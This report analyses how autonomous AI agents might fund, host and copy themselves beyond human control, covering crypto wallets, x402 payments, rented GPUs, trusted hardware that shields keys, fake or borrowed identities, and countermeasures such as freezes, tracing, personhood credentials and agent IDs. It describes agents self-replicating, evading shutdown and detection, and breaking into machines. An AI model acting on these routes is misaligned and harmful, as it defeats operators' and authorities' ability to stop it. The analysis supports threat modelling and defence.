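A bank can refuse to pay an agent's bills because it keeps the record of who owns the money. A cryptocurrency has no central record-keeper. Thousands of computers each hold a copy of a shared list of payments, called a blockchain, and add any new payment that follows the network's rules, which don't require payers to identify themselves.

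### A wallet that is only a key

A self-custodial wallet is a cryptocurrency account controlled only by whoever holds its secret key, with no firm in between. The key is a very large random number. Software calculates the account's public address from it, and nobody can practically work backwards from the address to the key. To pay someone, the holder uses the key to sign a message stating the amount and the recipient's address. Anyone can check the signature without seeing the key. If the signature is valid and the account has enough money, the network records the payment.

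A program can create its own cryptocurrency wallet by generating a key, without a firm that issues wallets and could refuse it one. Generating a key is free, takes a fraction of a second and works offline, so the program can have a new wallet for every customer or every copy of itself.

The holder also gives up a bank's protections. The blog of BlockEden.xyz, a blockchain company, reports that in February 2026 someone on X asked a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde for about $310 to treat an uncle's tetanus. The bot sent 5 per cent of the total supply of its own token, worth between $250,000 and $450,000. The network processes a mistaken payment like any other, and no bank can reverse it.

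*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a review by 25 researchers for the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), rejects some companies' claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. A wallet lets an agent pay without a person approving each payment, but ordinary payment systems can do that too, and the agent's operator can still switch off its server. Unlike ordinary payment systems, a cryptocurrency network treats an agent's payment exactly like a person's.

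### Paying for one request at a time

x402, a payment standard that Coinbase and Cloudflare launched in May 2025, lets a program buy from a website without opening an account there. For example, an agent that wants a weather forecast requests the page. The server replies with payment instructions and code 402, which the web's designers reserved for "payment required". The agent signs a payment from its wallet, and the server sends the forecast once it has verified the payment.

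According to Crypto Valley Journal's *The synergy between AI and blockchain is overstated* (2026), an x402 payment becomes final in about two seconds on one popular blockchain and 0.4 seconds on another, and the protocol charges no fee of its own. Earlier attempts at tiny online payments failed largely because people disliked deciding whether each page was worth a few cents, but an agent can make that decision by applying a rule.

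Nearly all x402 payments use stablecoins from companies such as Circle and Tether. Stablecoins give agents predictable prices, but they also put a company back in a position to block payments.

Operators can set limits too. The MetaMask Agent Wallet, which opened to 200 early users in June 2026, has daily spending limits and lists of permitted recipients. An agent that generates its own key has no such limits unless someone programs them in.

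### Renting chips from strangers

Decentralised GPU markets let people with spare chips rent them out for cryptocurrency. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes suppliers ranging from data-centre operators to people mining cryptocurrency at home. On Akash, one of the older markets, a customer posts an order for a machine and suppliers bid to provide it. The customer chooses a bid and puts money in escrow, from which the supplier is paid gradually until the money runs out or either side ends the rental. A customer needs only a funded wallet to place an order. io.net and Theta run similar markets. Some markets require at least an email address or a login from another service.

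These markets weaken identity checks much more than they weaken the ability to shut an agent down. An agent could rent a GPU without proving its identity, but the supplier is still a real person or business with an electricity bill and an internet provider, and it can end the rental like any other host.

It is hard to establish how much computing capacity these networks have. Akash's public statistics showed several hundred GPUs in 2025, including both data-centre chips and gaming cards. Other networks advertise far more, but a registered chip may be busy, switched off or not what its owner says it is. Allen and colleagues call for independent measurements of these networks and for ways to catch suppliers who lie about their hardware.

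In late 2025 Theta advertised savings of 50 to 70 per cent, and Akash reported average savings of 70 to 85 per cent compared with Amazon's cloud. An agent that already used a cheap host at $2.50 per chip-hour would save much less. But in the growth model, even a 20 per cent saving would cut the daily cost of a copy from $480 to $384 and raise growth from 7 to nearly 17 per cent a day.

Allen and colleagues think these markets suit running a finished model better than training one, because chips in different places usually communicate over the public internet. An agent running a leading model would still be better off with its eight or sixteen chips in the same building, so a market that mostly offers single gaming cards would be little use to it.

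### Whether an agent can already copy itself this way

Haseeb Qureshi, a crypto investor, claims that wallets and GPU clouds open to anyone already give an agent what it needs to replicate. In a podcast interview, Bankless' *Haseeb Quereshi* (2026), he also argues that an agent's clearest advantage over people is in crime, because nobody can jail an agent.

The IC3 review is more cautious. It uses the term Unstoppable Autonomous Agents for "autonomous agents that cannot be shut down", which may also have wallets, social-media accounts and other tools. Someone might release one deliberately, or an ordinary agent might escape and copy itself. As evidence that the necessary abilities are emerging, the review cites the rapid growth in the length of tasks agents can complete, the experiments in which agents copied themselves on a single machine, and an Anthropic model's ability to find and exploit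 unknown security flaws.

But Allen and colleagues think agents still can't fully replicate onto outside infrastructure, citing the 2025 RepliBench tests, in which agents struggled particularly with identity verification. Since those tests, Palisade's agents have spread to outside machines by breaking into them. The RepliBench finding is also weaker evidence against Qureshi's claim than it seems, because a market without identity checks removes the step that gave the agents particular trouble. Agents would still have to complete all the other steps unaided and find the money.

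The review's scepticism about wallets is somewhat more credible because many of its contributors work in the crypto industry. One of its two editors, Ari Juels, is chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, a blockchain company.

#### A program that rents its own servers

One of the most complete tests of the financial side used no AI model. For *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) wrote a program that shares freely licensed videos from an ordinary server. It rents the server with bitcoin through SporeStack, a marketplace that requires only a payment and an access token.

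Every 12 hours the program checks its finances. If it has less than 30 days of rent left, it buys more. If it can pay for a second server and still keep about 90 days of rent in reserve, it rents one, installs a copy of itself there and gives the copy 40 per cent of its remaining bitcoin. When it has less than two days of rent left, it sends its money to the surviving copy that has the most and lets its own server expire.

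Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the program on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the marketplace. With €10,000 and no income, it grew to 33 servers and ran out of money on day 153. With simulated income, it kept between 40 and 80 servers running over 510 days. Each copy inherited a slightly altered setting for how much rent to keep in reserve. Copies set to keep less multiplied faster when income was high, and those set to keep more did not survive interruptions in income any better. This gives some support to the growth model's assumption that agents would spend their profits on copies. Such a population would have little saved when a payment firm or host acted against it.

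Every server in the fleet also checked a public code repository once a minute and installed any change it found, so whoever controlled the repository could have shut down all the servers with one update. Dogariu and Pouwelse's collaborators are developing a voting system to replace this update mechanism. SporeStack is another possible point of control, because it has resold servers from conventional cloud firms such as DigitalOcean and Vultr, which could close its account.

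### What self-funding agents have earned

Spore.fun's agents came closest to covering their own costs. Each agent launched a meme coin, a joke token that people buy mainly hoping its price will rise, and paid for its computing from the proceeds. An agent whose coin reached a total value of $500,000 could create copies of itself with slightly altered settings. An agent whose coin didn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, was supposed to delete itself.

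Hu and Rong counted 13 offspring over four further generations. By 18 May 2025 only the original agent was still alive, with $114,072 in its wallet. That would rent the GLM-5.2 server for about 238 days, or a one-sixteenth share of it for more than ten years. However, the money came from speculators, who had evidently soon lost interest in most of the offspring's coins.

The agents also needed a lot of help from their developers. Automated traders called snipers ruined the first launches by buying up new coins the moment they appeared, and the developers rewrote the launch code twice in response. The agents found their buyers on X, which limits accounts to 2,400 posts a day and requires a verified phone number for API access.

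An agent can also get money as a gift. Terminal of Truths, an art project by the AI researcher Andy Ayrey, persuaded the investor Marc Andreessen to send it $50,000 in bitcoin.

Ordinary work has paid much less. In *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), six agents tried to support themselves on the open internet for about twelve weeks. The researchers removed an instruction not to pursue self-preservation and gave the agents a starting balance of $600. No agent earned enough to sustain itself, so from 9 May the researchers paid $15 a day to keep the agents running. On day 85 a stranger bought one agent's book of essays for $5, the equivalent of eight hours of that allowance.

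People created the OpenLife agents' accounts and repaired failures. Phone checks and CAPTCHAs kept shutting the agents out. Masumori and colleagues blame the agents as well as the internet, because the same models that solved assigned problems well were much worse at finding problems they could earn money by solving.

Sigil Wen's Automaton, released in early 2026, is a kit for building such agents. Documentation from Conway, the platform behind it, describes how a new agent generates a wallet and uses it to sign in and obtain an access key, with no email address or password. The creator writes the first instruction, and the agent then repeatedly checks its balance, chooses an action and carries it out. It can buy model output and manage domain names. Wen said that thousands of these agents were running, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), but he was counting programs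 that contacted GitHub for updates, which doesn't measure their income. The article also mentions a maxed-out credit card, so bank credit may have been paying for part of the experiment.

Claims about rich trading agents need similar caution. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence of Autonomous* reports that a survey of more than 1,900 projects found no clear evidence on most platforms that agents were making the trades. Investors were willing to fund the idea of autonomous agents whether or not the agents worked. The projects' tokens had a combined value of over $3 billion, while their holders had lost $191.7 million.

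### Agents that the machine's owner cannot inspect

Whoever owns a server can normally read everything on it, including an agent's wallet key, and take the money. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose memory is closed to the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the people who run it. An agent can use it as follows:

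1. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the agent's code as it loads.
2. The agent generates its wallet key inside the protected memory and stores it only in encrypted form.
3. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that code with this fingerprint is running. Outsiders check the signature using the manufacturer's records.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes research extending this protection from ordinary processors to the accelerators that run AI models. The Phala network, which hosted Spore.fun, rents out secure machines for cryptocurrency. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* presents the agent TEE_HEE, which used the technique to prove that it alone controlled its X account, so readers could rule out that a person was writing the posts.

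An agent running on secure hardware can still be stopped. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* cites Spore.fun as an example of agents that no human can stop, but Hu and Rong report that its developers had a kill switch. Even without one, the machine's owner can turn off the power, and the network's operators can stop routing work to the machine. Allen and colleagues add that the hardware's protection depends on the manufacturer having built the chip honestly and kept no copy of its secret key, and that attackers may find flaws in the hardware.

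Secure servers mainly make an agent's money harder to confiscate. Police who seized an ordinary server could copy the wallet key and move the coins. Seizing a secure server would stop the agent running on it, but police probably could not reach its money, and another copy of the agent with access to the same wallet could keep spending it.

Attestation can also help people control agents. Allen and colleagues suggest building spending caps into the blockchain programs that agents use, along with circuit breakers that suspend an agent if it suddenly spends much faster than usual. A seller could refuse any agent that didn't prove it was running code with such limits.

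### Freezing, tracing and converting

A stablecoin's program usually contains a list of blocked addresses that only the issuer can edit. Once the issuer adds an address, the program rejects every transfer the holder signs, even though the signatures are still valid. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, said in February 2026 that it had frozen about $4.2 billion over links to crime. According to the analytics firm AMLBot, Tether froze about $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2025, while Circle, which generally waits for a court order or sanctions listing, froze about $109 million.

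These are large sums, but the issuer first has to know which addresses to block. An agent can change stablecoins into bitcoin or ether, which have no issuer, within minutes of being paid. In the growth model, payment firms had to freeze 12 per cent of an agent's income to stop its growth. They could freeze far less than that if the agent held stablecoins only briefly, though the agent's savings could then lose a third of their value in a bad month.

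Public ledgers make it easier to find an agent's wallet addresses. Anyone can see every payment on most blockchains, and analytics firms look for patterns that link wallets to each other. An investigator without a warrant could buy something from an agent for a dollar and follow the dollar to other wallets, and perhaps to the company that rents the agent its server. An agent can make tracing harder by using a new wallet for each sale or a currency such as Zcash, which can hide the parties and amounts.

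Tracing often ends at an exchange, a firm that trades cryptocurrency for ordinary money and has to identify its customers. Most landlords, advertisers and software companies want ordinary money, which is why Denton replies that agents must pass through the regulated system.

#### The rules in 2026

Wu (2026) points out in *Where AI meets blockchain* that when regulators wrote most crypto rules, they did not expect software to make transactions with no human involved. The rules mostly cover firms that hold or exchange other people's money.

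| | Self-custodial wallets | Exchanges | Stablecoin issuers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | People may hold and spend their own coins without registering | Must identify customers and report suspected crime | The GENIUS Act of 2025 requires the ability to freeze tokens; it takes effect by 18 January 2027 |
| European Union | Legal, with no general duty to register | Must check whether the customer controls a self-custodial wallet on transfers above €1,000; may not offer anonymous accounts from July 2027 | Need authorisation under the EU's crypto law, MiCA |
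| Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international anti-money-laundering standards | Standards do not directly cover payments between two such wallets | Countries should license them and make them pass on the names of senders and recipients | A March 2026 report urged countries to consider requiring the ability to freeze tokens |

US rules on virtual currency date from 2013, when the Treasury's financial-crime unit distinguished people who use it from firms that exchange or administer it. Allen and colleagues point out that an agent paying other agents from its own wallet never reaches the points where these rules apply.

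The European check on self-custodial wallets might catch an agent with no operator, but only when it deals with an exchange. A person fronting for the agent could pass the check easily by showing a passport and having the agent sign a message with the wallet's key, which exchanges commonly ask customers to do.

### Tornado Cash and code with no owner

The United States has tried to act against Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes people's coins. A user deposits coins and later withdraws the same amount to a new wallet, using a cryptographic proof that doesn't reveal which deposit was theirs. The developers had given up the ability to change the core programs, so nobody controlled them and they would run for as long as Ethereum did.

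In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, saying that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion. Circle froze about $75,000 of its tokens at the listed addresses. Tornado Cash's website went offline and use fell sharply, but its programs kept working.

Six users of Tornado Cash, supported by Coinbase, sued the Treasury for putting it on the sanctions list. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. Sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreign person or organisation has an interest. The court held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs were not property, because nobody could own them or keep anyone else from using them. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list in March 2025.

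Prosecutors had more success against the developers. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in 2024. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. Allen and colleagues explain that the American case depended on Storm running the service rather than writing its code. They say it is unclear whom prosecutors could charge on this basis if an agent runs a service with no human directing it.

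The court's reasoning would protect an agent less than it protected Tornado Cash. An agent runs on a server that somebody owns, and a court can order the owner to turn it off. The agent's coins are also much easier to treat as property, because whoever has the key can keep others from spending them. American prosecutors can sue to confiscate property without charging its owner, and already do so with stolen cryptocurrency. Qureshi is right that nobody can jail an agent, but a court can order its coins confiscated without jailing anyone. A stablecoin's issuer can give the government a way to collect the coins, but to collect bitcoin the government needs the key, which may be locked inside secure hardware.

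Listing an ownerless agent under sanctions would be harder because the law is written for people, organisations and countries, though Congress could change that. A listing would mainly help exchanges, issuers and hosts identify which wallets to refuse, as the Tornado Cash listing did.

### How much an agent could buy without leaving crypto

An agent with only cryptocurrency could already buy the output of open-weight models, cheap servers, GPU time and data from websites that accept x402. This is probably enough for a single agent. At $15 a day, which kept the OpenLife agents running, Terminal of Truths' $50,000 would last about nine years, as long as bitcoin held its value and no host turned the agent away. On a server that costs $480 a day, it would last 104 days.

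The copies would find it much harder to multiply than to keep running. They would need income in cryptocurrency, most of which has so far come from speculators, and they would need hardware. If Akash had 500 GPUs, all suitable and available, they would make about 62 eight-GPU servers, and a population growing by 7 per cent a day from a single copy would fill them in about two months. Other markets would allow more growth, but the copies would probably bid against each other and push up rents, which alone could stop the growth. They could then turn to larger hosts that require a payment card and a name, or to smaller models that run on a single gaming GPU and earn less.

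An agent with a willing operator can get bitcoin more easily, because the operator can pass an exchange's identity check, buy the bitcoin and send it to the agent's wallet every month.

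## Opening online accounts and registering domains

An agent that can pay for a server with Bitcoin still has to open accounts for other services, and it needs an email address to sign up for almost all of them. It can store its programs on a code-hosting site for new copies of itself to download. It can find customers and get paid through marketplaces and freelance sites, and reach an audience on social networks, as Spore.fun's agents did on X. When a platform closes an account, the agent may also lose its reviews, contacts and any earnings the platform hasn't yet paid out.

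In the growth model, cutting daily income from $600 to $530 was enough to stop the growth, so platforms would only have to stop each copy from earning for about four days a month. Replacing an account could easily take longer than that, since a new seller has no reviews. The effect of closing accounts therefore depends on how hard it is to open new ones.

### What the sign-up checks prove

Platforms mostly use five checks, often in combination.

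| Check | What passing it shows | What it costs an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Someone or something solved a puzzle | A few seconds; more for people with poor sight |
| Phone number | Someone can read texts sent to that number | A minute, and a number that helps companies track the user |
| Payment card | A card company has issued a working card | Little for cardholders; the check shuts out everyone else |
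| Identity document | Someone has the document, or a picture of it | Several minutes, and a copy of the document in another company's files |
| Live face check | The face on camera resembles the one on the document | A few more minutes, and a recording of the user's face |

None of these checks shows who will use the account later. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, also doubt that the checks are as reliable as they used to be. AI systems can solve CAPTCHAs, and people will solve them on a bot's behalf for a fraction of a cent. Virtual cards weaken the card check. AI tools can produce a convincing selfie of a person holding a driving licence. American government guidance has suggested asking applicants to move their heads during a video call to show that it isn't a recording, but AI-generated faces can increasingly do that too.

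Some documents are much harder to fake. Many passports contain a chip with digitally signed data, which a service can read instead of relying on a photograph of the page. Reading the chip stops forgeries, but it can't show whether the owner has lent the passport to someone else.

#### The price of a phone check

Phone verification has the best public figures. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what vendors charge to get a fake account past text-message verification on more than 500 platforms. The researchers analysed a year of these prices, up to July 2025, in *Science*.

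The average price of phone verification for a fake account was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. Regulation can apparently make fake accounts many times more expensive, but a buyer can often register an account in a cheap country and use it in another. This is less effective on WhatsApp and Telegram, where other users can see the phone number's country, and verification for these apps costs around a dollar on average.

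When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor succeeded 21 per cent of the time and another over 90 per cent. At the lower rate, a working account would cost about $1.24 at the average American price, assuming the vendor charges for failures. Twenty such accounts would add about $25 to the cost of a new copy, far less than the $1,400 that identity checks had to add to stop growth in the growth model.

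Verification is an obstacle as well as price. Phone checks and CAPTCHAs repeatedly blocked the OpenLife agents in 2026, and identity verification was particularly hard for agents in the British government's 2025 tests. These agents weren't trying to buy fake accounts, so their failures show that the checks stop a fairly well-behaved agent more often than a determined one.

To protect existing accounts, like the ones OpenAI's agents took over, a platform has to secure the login. The specialists interviewed for *Fraudulent advertising and account integrity*, a report by the British communications regulator Ofcom, say that verification checks and a second login step can greatly reduce unauthorised access, with some inconvenience to legitimate users.

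### Borrowed identities and the North Korean workers

There is less public data on how often document and face checks fail, but a series of American prosecutions shows that the same scheme can defeat them repeatedly. North Korea earns money for its weapons programmes by having skilled IT workers take remote jobs under other people's names. Hiring these workers can violate sanctions, so employers and freelance sites have good reason to check applicants' identities.

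Three Americans sentenced in March 2026 had willingly lent their identities to overseas workers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme*, the workers used these identities to get through video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting, and to open bank accounts for their pay. The checks could confirm who the lender was, but not who would do the work.

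The three lenders together earned about 5 per cent of the $1.28 million in salaries that the scheme collected. One earned at least $3,450, another $4,500 and the third, a serving soldier, $51,397. Even the smallest of these payments would be a lot for an agent. If every new copy needed its own front at $3,450, the cost of a copy in the growth model would rise from $1,000 to $4,450 and the population would shrink. If three copies shared one front, each would cost $2,150 and the population could just about keep growing.

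Other schemes used stolen identities on a larger scale. Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman sentenced in July 2025, helped workers use 68 stolen identities to get jobs at 309 American companies, and the scheme brought in over $17 million (IRS, *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme*, 2025). Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, managed as many as 871 identities, which workers bought or rented to use on freelance platforms, according to the US Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*. His case is the most relevant to agents, because an agent without an employer would look for work on freelance sites.

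Shell companies can also provide a false identity. In a fraudulent remote IT worker scheme that reached more than 100 employers, two men in New Jersey set up companies with bank accounts but no staff or business, so that the workers would seem affiliated with legitimate American companies. The US Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* says the scheme ran from about 2021 to October 2024 and earned over $5 million.

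These cases are weak evidence of how often the checks work, because prosecutors describe the applications that succeeded. Some checks evidently held, since Chapman's workers also tried to get jobs at two US government agencies and generally failed. The workers were also people backed by a state, and they could talk their way through an interview. An agent would have to recruit its own helpers and keep them from backing out.

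Recruiting them may not be very hard. Greig's *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (2026) describes an October 2026 FBI notice about Americans who are paid to appear on camera, verify false identities, or supply fingerprints and urine samples. The recruiters look for people in financial difficulty and often claim to be Chinese workers who need a temporary presence in the United States, or Eastern Europeans displaced by war, so the helpers may not know whom they are working for. They still risk prison. Chapman got eight and a half years, and the US Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* reports that by May 2026 American courts had sentenced eight people in five months for hosting the workers' laptops.

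#### Watching accounts after sign-up

Governments now advise platforms to keep checking. IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which the FBI's internet crime centre published in July on behalf of several countries, recommends stricter document reviews and in-person interviews. It also lists signs of an account that someone else is running:

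- several accounts share one identity document or internet address;
- the name on the account differs from the name on the bank account that receives the money;
- the user stays logged in for unusually long periods, or works an implausible number of hours.

An agent would show the last of these signs unless it deliberately slowed down, which would reduce its income. But a freelancer who openly uses an agent would show it too, so a platform that allows such agents would have to rely more on the other two signs. An agent with one front and one matching bank account would show neither of those.

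### Domain names

A domain name, such as example.com, is a readable address that the internet's directory translates into the numerical address of a server. Registrars sell domain names, and a registry keeps the master list for each ending, such as .com. ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, sets rules for .com and other general endings through its contracts with registrars and registries. Countries make their own rules for national endings, such as .dk.

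#### What the registrar knows

ICANN's rules require a registrar to collect the customer's name, postal address, email address and phone number. Within 15 days the registrar must confirm that the email address or the phone number works, usually by sending a message that the customer has to answer. The registrar doesn't have to see an identity document, so an agent with a working inbox can pass this check under an invented name, although the registrar may suspend the domain if it later learns the details are false.

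European law requires more. Article 28 of the NIS2 directive, which took effect in 2023, requires registries and registrars to keep "accurate and complete" registration data, according to the DNS Research Federation. They must also provide specific data in response to lawful and justified requests. The European Union's *Article 28, Database of domain name registration data* (2022) gives them 72 hours to reply and requires them to have procedures for verifying the data.

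The directive leaves each country to decide what verification means. *Uniform implementation of NIS2 article 28 remains a long way off*, from SIDN, which runs the Dutch .nl ending, criticises Article 28 for not specifying who must verify the data, which data or how. Denmark chose a strict version. According to *Implementation of NIS2*, the Danish registry, Punktum dk, requires an identity check when someone registers a name, when their details change and when the data look suspicious. An agent can avoid these checks by choosing a different domain ending.

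#### How fast a domain disappears

A registrar or registry suspends a domain by marking it as on hold, which removes it from the directory within minutes. Some visitors may still reach the site for hours, and occasionally for up to two days, because internet providers keep copies of earlier lookups. The server keeps running, and anyone who has its numerical address can still connect to it.

Deciding to suspend a domain usually takes much longer. ICANN's contracts require registrars to review well-founded police reports of illegal activity within 24 hours. Since April 2024, registrars have also had to act promptly when they have good evidence that someone is using a domain for phishing, malware or a few similar abuses, but the contracts set no deadline for removing the domain. An agent that sells adequate reports from its own website would not be doing any of these things.

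Didenko's case illustrates the delay. He sold identities through Upworksell.com, and workers had been using them since 2021. The Justice Department seized the domain in May 2024 and redirected its visitors to the FBI. In the New Jersey case, the FBI seized four domains in October 2024, when the scheme was about three years old.

Losing a domain would have little effect on many agents. A program that only sends requests to other computers doesn't need one. An agent that needs customers to find it can use a marketplace profile, an ordinary email address or the free web address that many hosting companies provide. Suspending a domain would disrupt an agent most if it had spent months building a clientele there, or if all its copies fetched instructions from that domain.

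### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues looked for a check that a capable AI could not pass and that would still let people stay anonymous. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities. Their proposal relies on two things AI cannot do, which are to appear in person as a human being and to break modern cryptography. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real and distinct human, without revealing which one. It works roughly as follows:

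1. A person applies to an issuer, such as a government or a private organisation. The issuer checks that the applicant is human and has not had a credential from it before. It can do this with identity documents, with a body measurement such as an iris scan, or by asking people it already trusts to vouch for the applicant.
2. The person's phone creates a pair of keys. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid credentials, and the secret key stays on the phone. The issuer can record that a passport number has been used without recording which key belongs to it.
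3. When a website asks for proof, the phone uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The site learns that the visitor holds one of the keys on the list but cannot tell which.
4. The phone also gives the site a pseudonym, which stays the same whenever that person returns.

A common way to make the pseudonym is

$$\text{pseudonym} = H(\text{secret key},\ \text{name of the site})$$

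where *H* is a hash function, a calculation that practically nobody can reverse. The same person always gets the same pseudonym on one site, so the site can count their accounts and keep them out after a ban. On another site the result is entirely different, so the two companies cannot match their users, even with the issuer's help.

If a site accepts credentials from five issuers and allows three accounts for each credential, one person can open at most 15 accounts. Opening 1,000 would require the credentials of at least 67 people. Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers to one, even though this raises the limit on accounts per person, because a single issuer would have too much power over who can take part in online life.

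A personhood credential works much like a cap on the number of accounts an agent can open. An operator can get a credential honestly and let an agent use it, but the agent can then open only as many accounts as the site allows one person. An agent with no operator cannot enrol, but it could keep using a credential that its former owner left on a server. Adler and colleagues therefore want credentials to expire, or holders to prove at intervals that they still have them. They also suggest that people could use the credentials to vouch for agents. A site could then suspend the person behind a harmful agent without learning their name, though a victim who wanted to sue would need to identify them.

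#### Lending, trust and exclusion

The North Korean cases suggest that the most serious weakness is lending, since someone who will give fingerprints for a stranger would probably lend a credential too. If sites don't limit how many accounts a credential can open, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", in which people verify accounts and hand them over to AI. With a limit, each lender can supply only a few accounts, and each ban uses up one of them. Lending still works for an agent that needs only one good account on one freelance site.

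An issuer could also create credentials for people who don't exist, and the privacy protections would make these hard to detect from how they are used. A hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents. Outside audits and a choice of issuers would help with both problems, but only if websites are willing to stop accepting credentials from an issuer with millions of users.

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to an estimate cited by Adler and colleagues, and could not enrol for a credential that requires one. Iris scans would let many of them enrol, but civil-liberties groups object to collecting such data. A site could make the credential optional and give holders extra privileges. That would exclude fewer people, but agents could still use the basic service.

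#### World's iris scanners

The largest deployment of a related system is World, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded. Adler and colleagues disclose that connection and say they don't endorse any particular system. World announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. By April 2026 it had about 17.9 million, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). That is roughly 0.2 per cent of the world's population, so few large sites could require it without turning away most of their users.

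World offers three levels of proof: a selfie, a government identity document, or an iris scan by a device called an orb. Each website chooses which level to require. Selfies give a much weaker guarantee because AI can imitate them. Tinder was extending a trial from Japan to the United States, Zoom planned to use World to guard against faked video callers, and DocuSign was testing it for signatures. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World also launched tools for banks in October 2026.

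In October 2025 the Philippine privacy authority ordered World to stop scanning irises, citing violations of the country's data privacy law (OECD's *Philippines Halts AI Iris-Scanning Over Data Privacy Violations* (2025)). The next month Thailand told World to suspend its service and delete the data of 1.2 million people (OECD's *Thailand Orders Deletion of 1.2 Million Iris Scans from Worldcoin Project* (2025)). Deletion protects those people's privacy, but it could weaken the limit of one credential per person, because an issuer that keeps no record of an iris cannot recognise it if it is scanned again.

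### Companies that let agents sign up

Some firms now let agents open accounts, though others are looking for better ways to keep software out. On 30 April 2026 the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare announced that agents could open accounts with it, buy domain names, start paid subscriptions and publish software, through a system it designed with the payment company Stripe. According to Cloudflare (2026), the user logs in to Stripe and tells an agent what to build. The agent picks the services it needs from a catalogue. Stripe vouches for the user's identity, and Cloudflare creates an account and returns an access key that the agent can use immediately.

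The user still has to accept Cloudflare's terms and provide a payment method. The agent never receives the card number, because Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token instead. By default the agent can spend no more than $100 a month with any one provider.

Other services keep different links to a person, and at least one keeps none.

| Service | What an agent can do | Link to a human |
|---|---|---|
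| Cloudflare, through Stripe | Open an account, buy a domain, publish software | Stripe login, accepted terms, the user's payment method and a spending cap |
| PlanetScale, through Cloudflare | Create a database | The user's Cloudflare login and payment method |
| World's AgentKit | Show a website that a verified person authorised it | That person's credential, without their name |
| Conway | Sign in, buy model output, manage domain names | None; a cryptocurrency wallet is enough |

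AgentKit, which DL News describes, is meant for purchases and bookings rather than for opening accounts, but a site could use it for both.

The $100 cap significantly restricts an agent that runs its own large model, since it would pay for only about five hours on the $480-a-day server. For an agent that calls a hosted model, $100 a month is plenty for an ordinary server, and the cap applies to each provider separately, so ten providers would allow $1,000. The user can also raise the cap, so a willing operator would find the arrangement convenient and hardly limiting.

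Signing up through Stripe could make an agent easier to cut off, though. If an agent signs up with ten companies separately, somebody must find and close ten accounts. If it signs up with all of them through Stripe, one company knows about every account and can stop paying for them together. This advantage shrinks as more firms take on Stripe's role. Cloudflare says any platform with signed-in users can do so, and a platform that asked its users only for an email address could confirm very little about who they are.

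If the operator loses interest, the agent can keep renewing its server and domain until the card expires. Regular checks that the operator is still there would catch this, but would bring back some of the manual steps the service was designed to remove.

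## Digital identities for AI agents

When an agent signs up with Cloudflare through Stripe, Cloudflare relies on Stripe to confirm that a known person sent it. Most websites have no such intermediary and have to guess whether a request came from a person or a program, and who is responsible for the program. An agent ID, a verifiable record that ties an agent to its operator, its permissions or both, could provide this information. Payment firms call checking an agent's sender and permissions "know your agent", after banks' know-your-customer checks.

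Many agents now act under their users' identities. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes agents that use a browser as the user, so the service can't tell them apart from the user. It suggests building on OAuth, a standard that lets someone give a calendar app access to their airline bookings without sharing a password. The app presents a token, a piece of data that shows what the app may do. If an agent's token identified both the user and the agent, a bank could block a misbehaving agent without blocking the user.

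### What an agent ID contains

Three papers co-written by the AI governance researcher Alan Chan develop the idea in detail. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) starts from the individual chat session or running task, which it calls an instance. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds ways to link an agent to a legally responsible person and to certify facts about the agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on proving what a user has allowed an agent to do.

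| | Chan and colleagues, 2024 | Chan and colleagues, 2025 | South and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | An identifier and information about the system | An identifier, certificates and, where needed, a link to a person or company | Three tokens: for the user, the agent and the permission |
| Issuer | The deployer, a company that runs the AI system for users | Deployers, auditors or other certifiers | An identity provider such as Google vouches for the user and registers the agent; the user signs the permission |
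| Attached to | One instance | One instance and, where needed, its operator | The user, the agent and the permission |
| How a service checks it | Verifies the issuer's signature and that the ID belongs to this instance | Verifies each certificate and that it belongs to this instance | Verifies the tokens with the identity provider |
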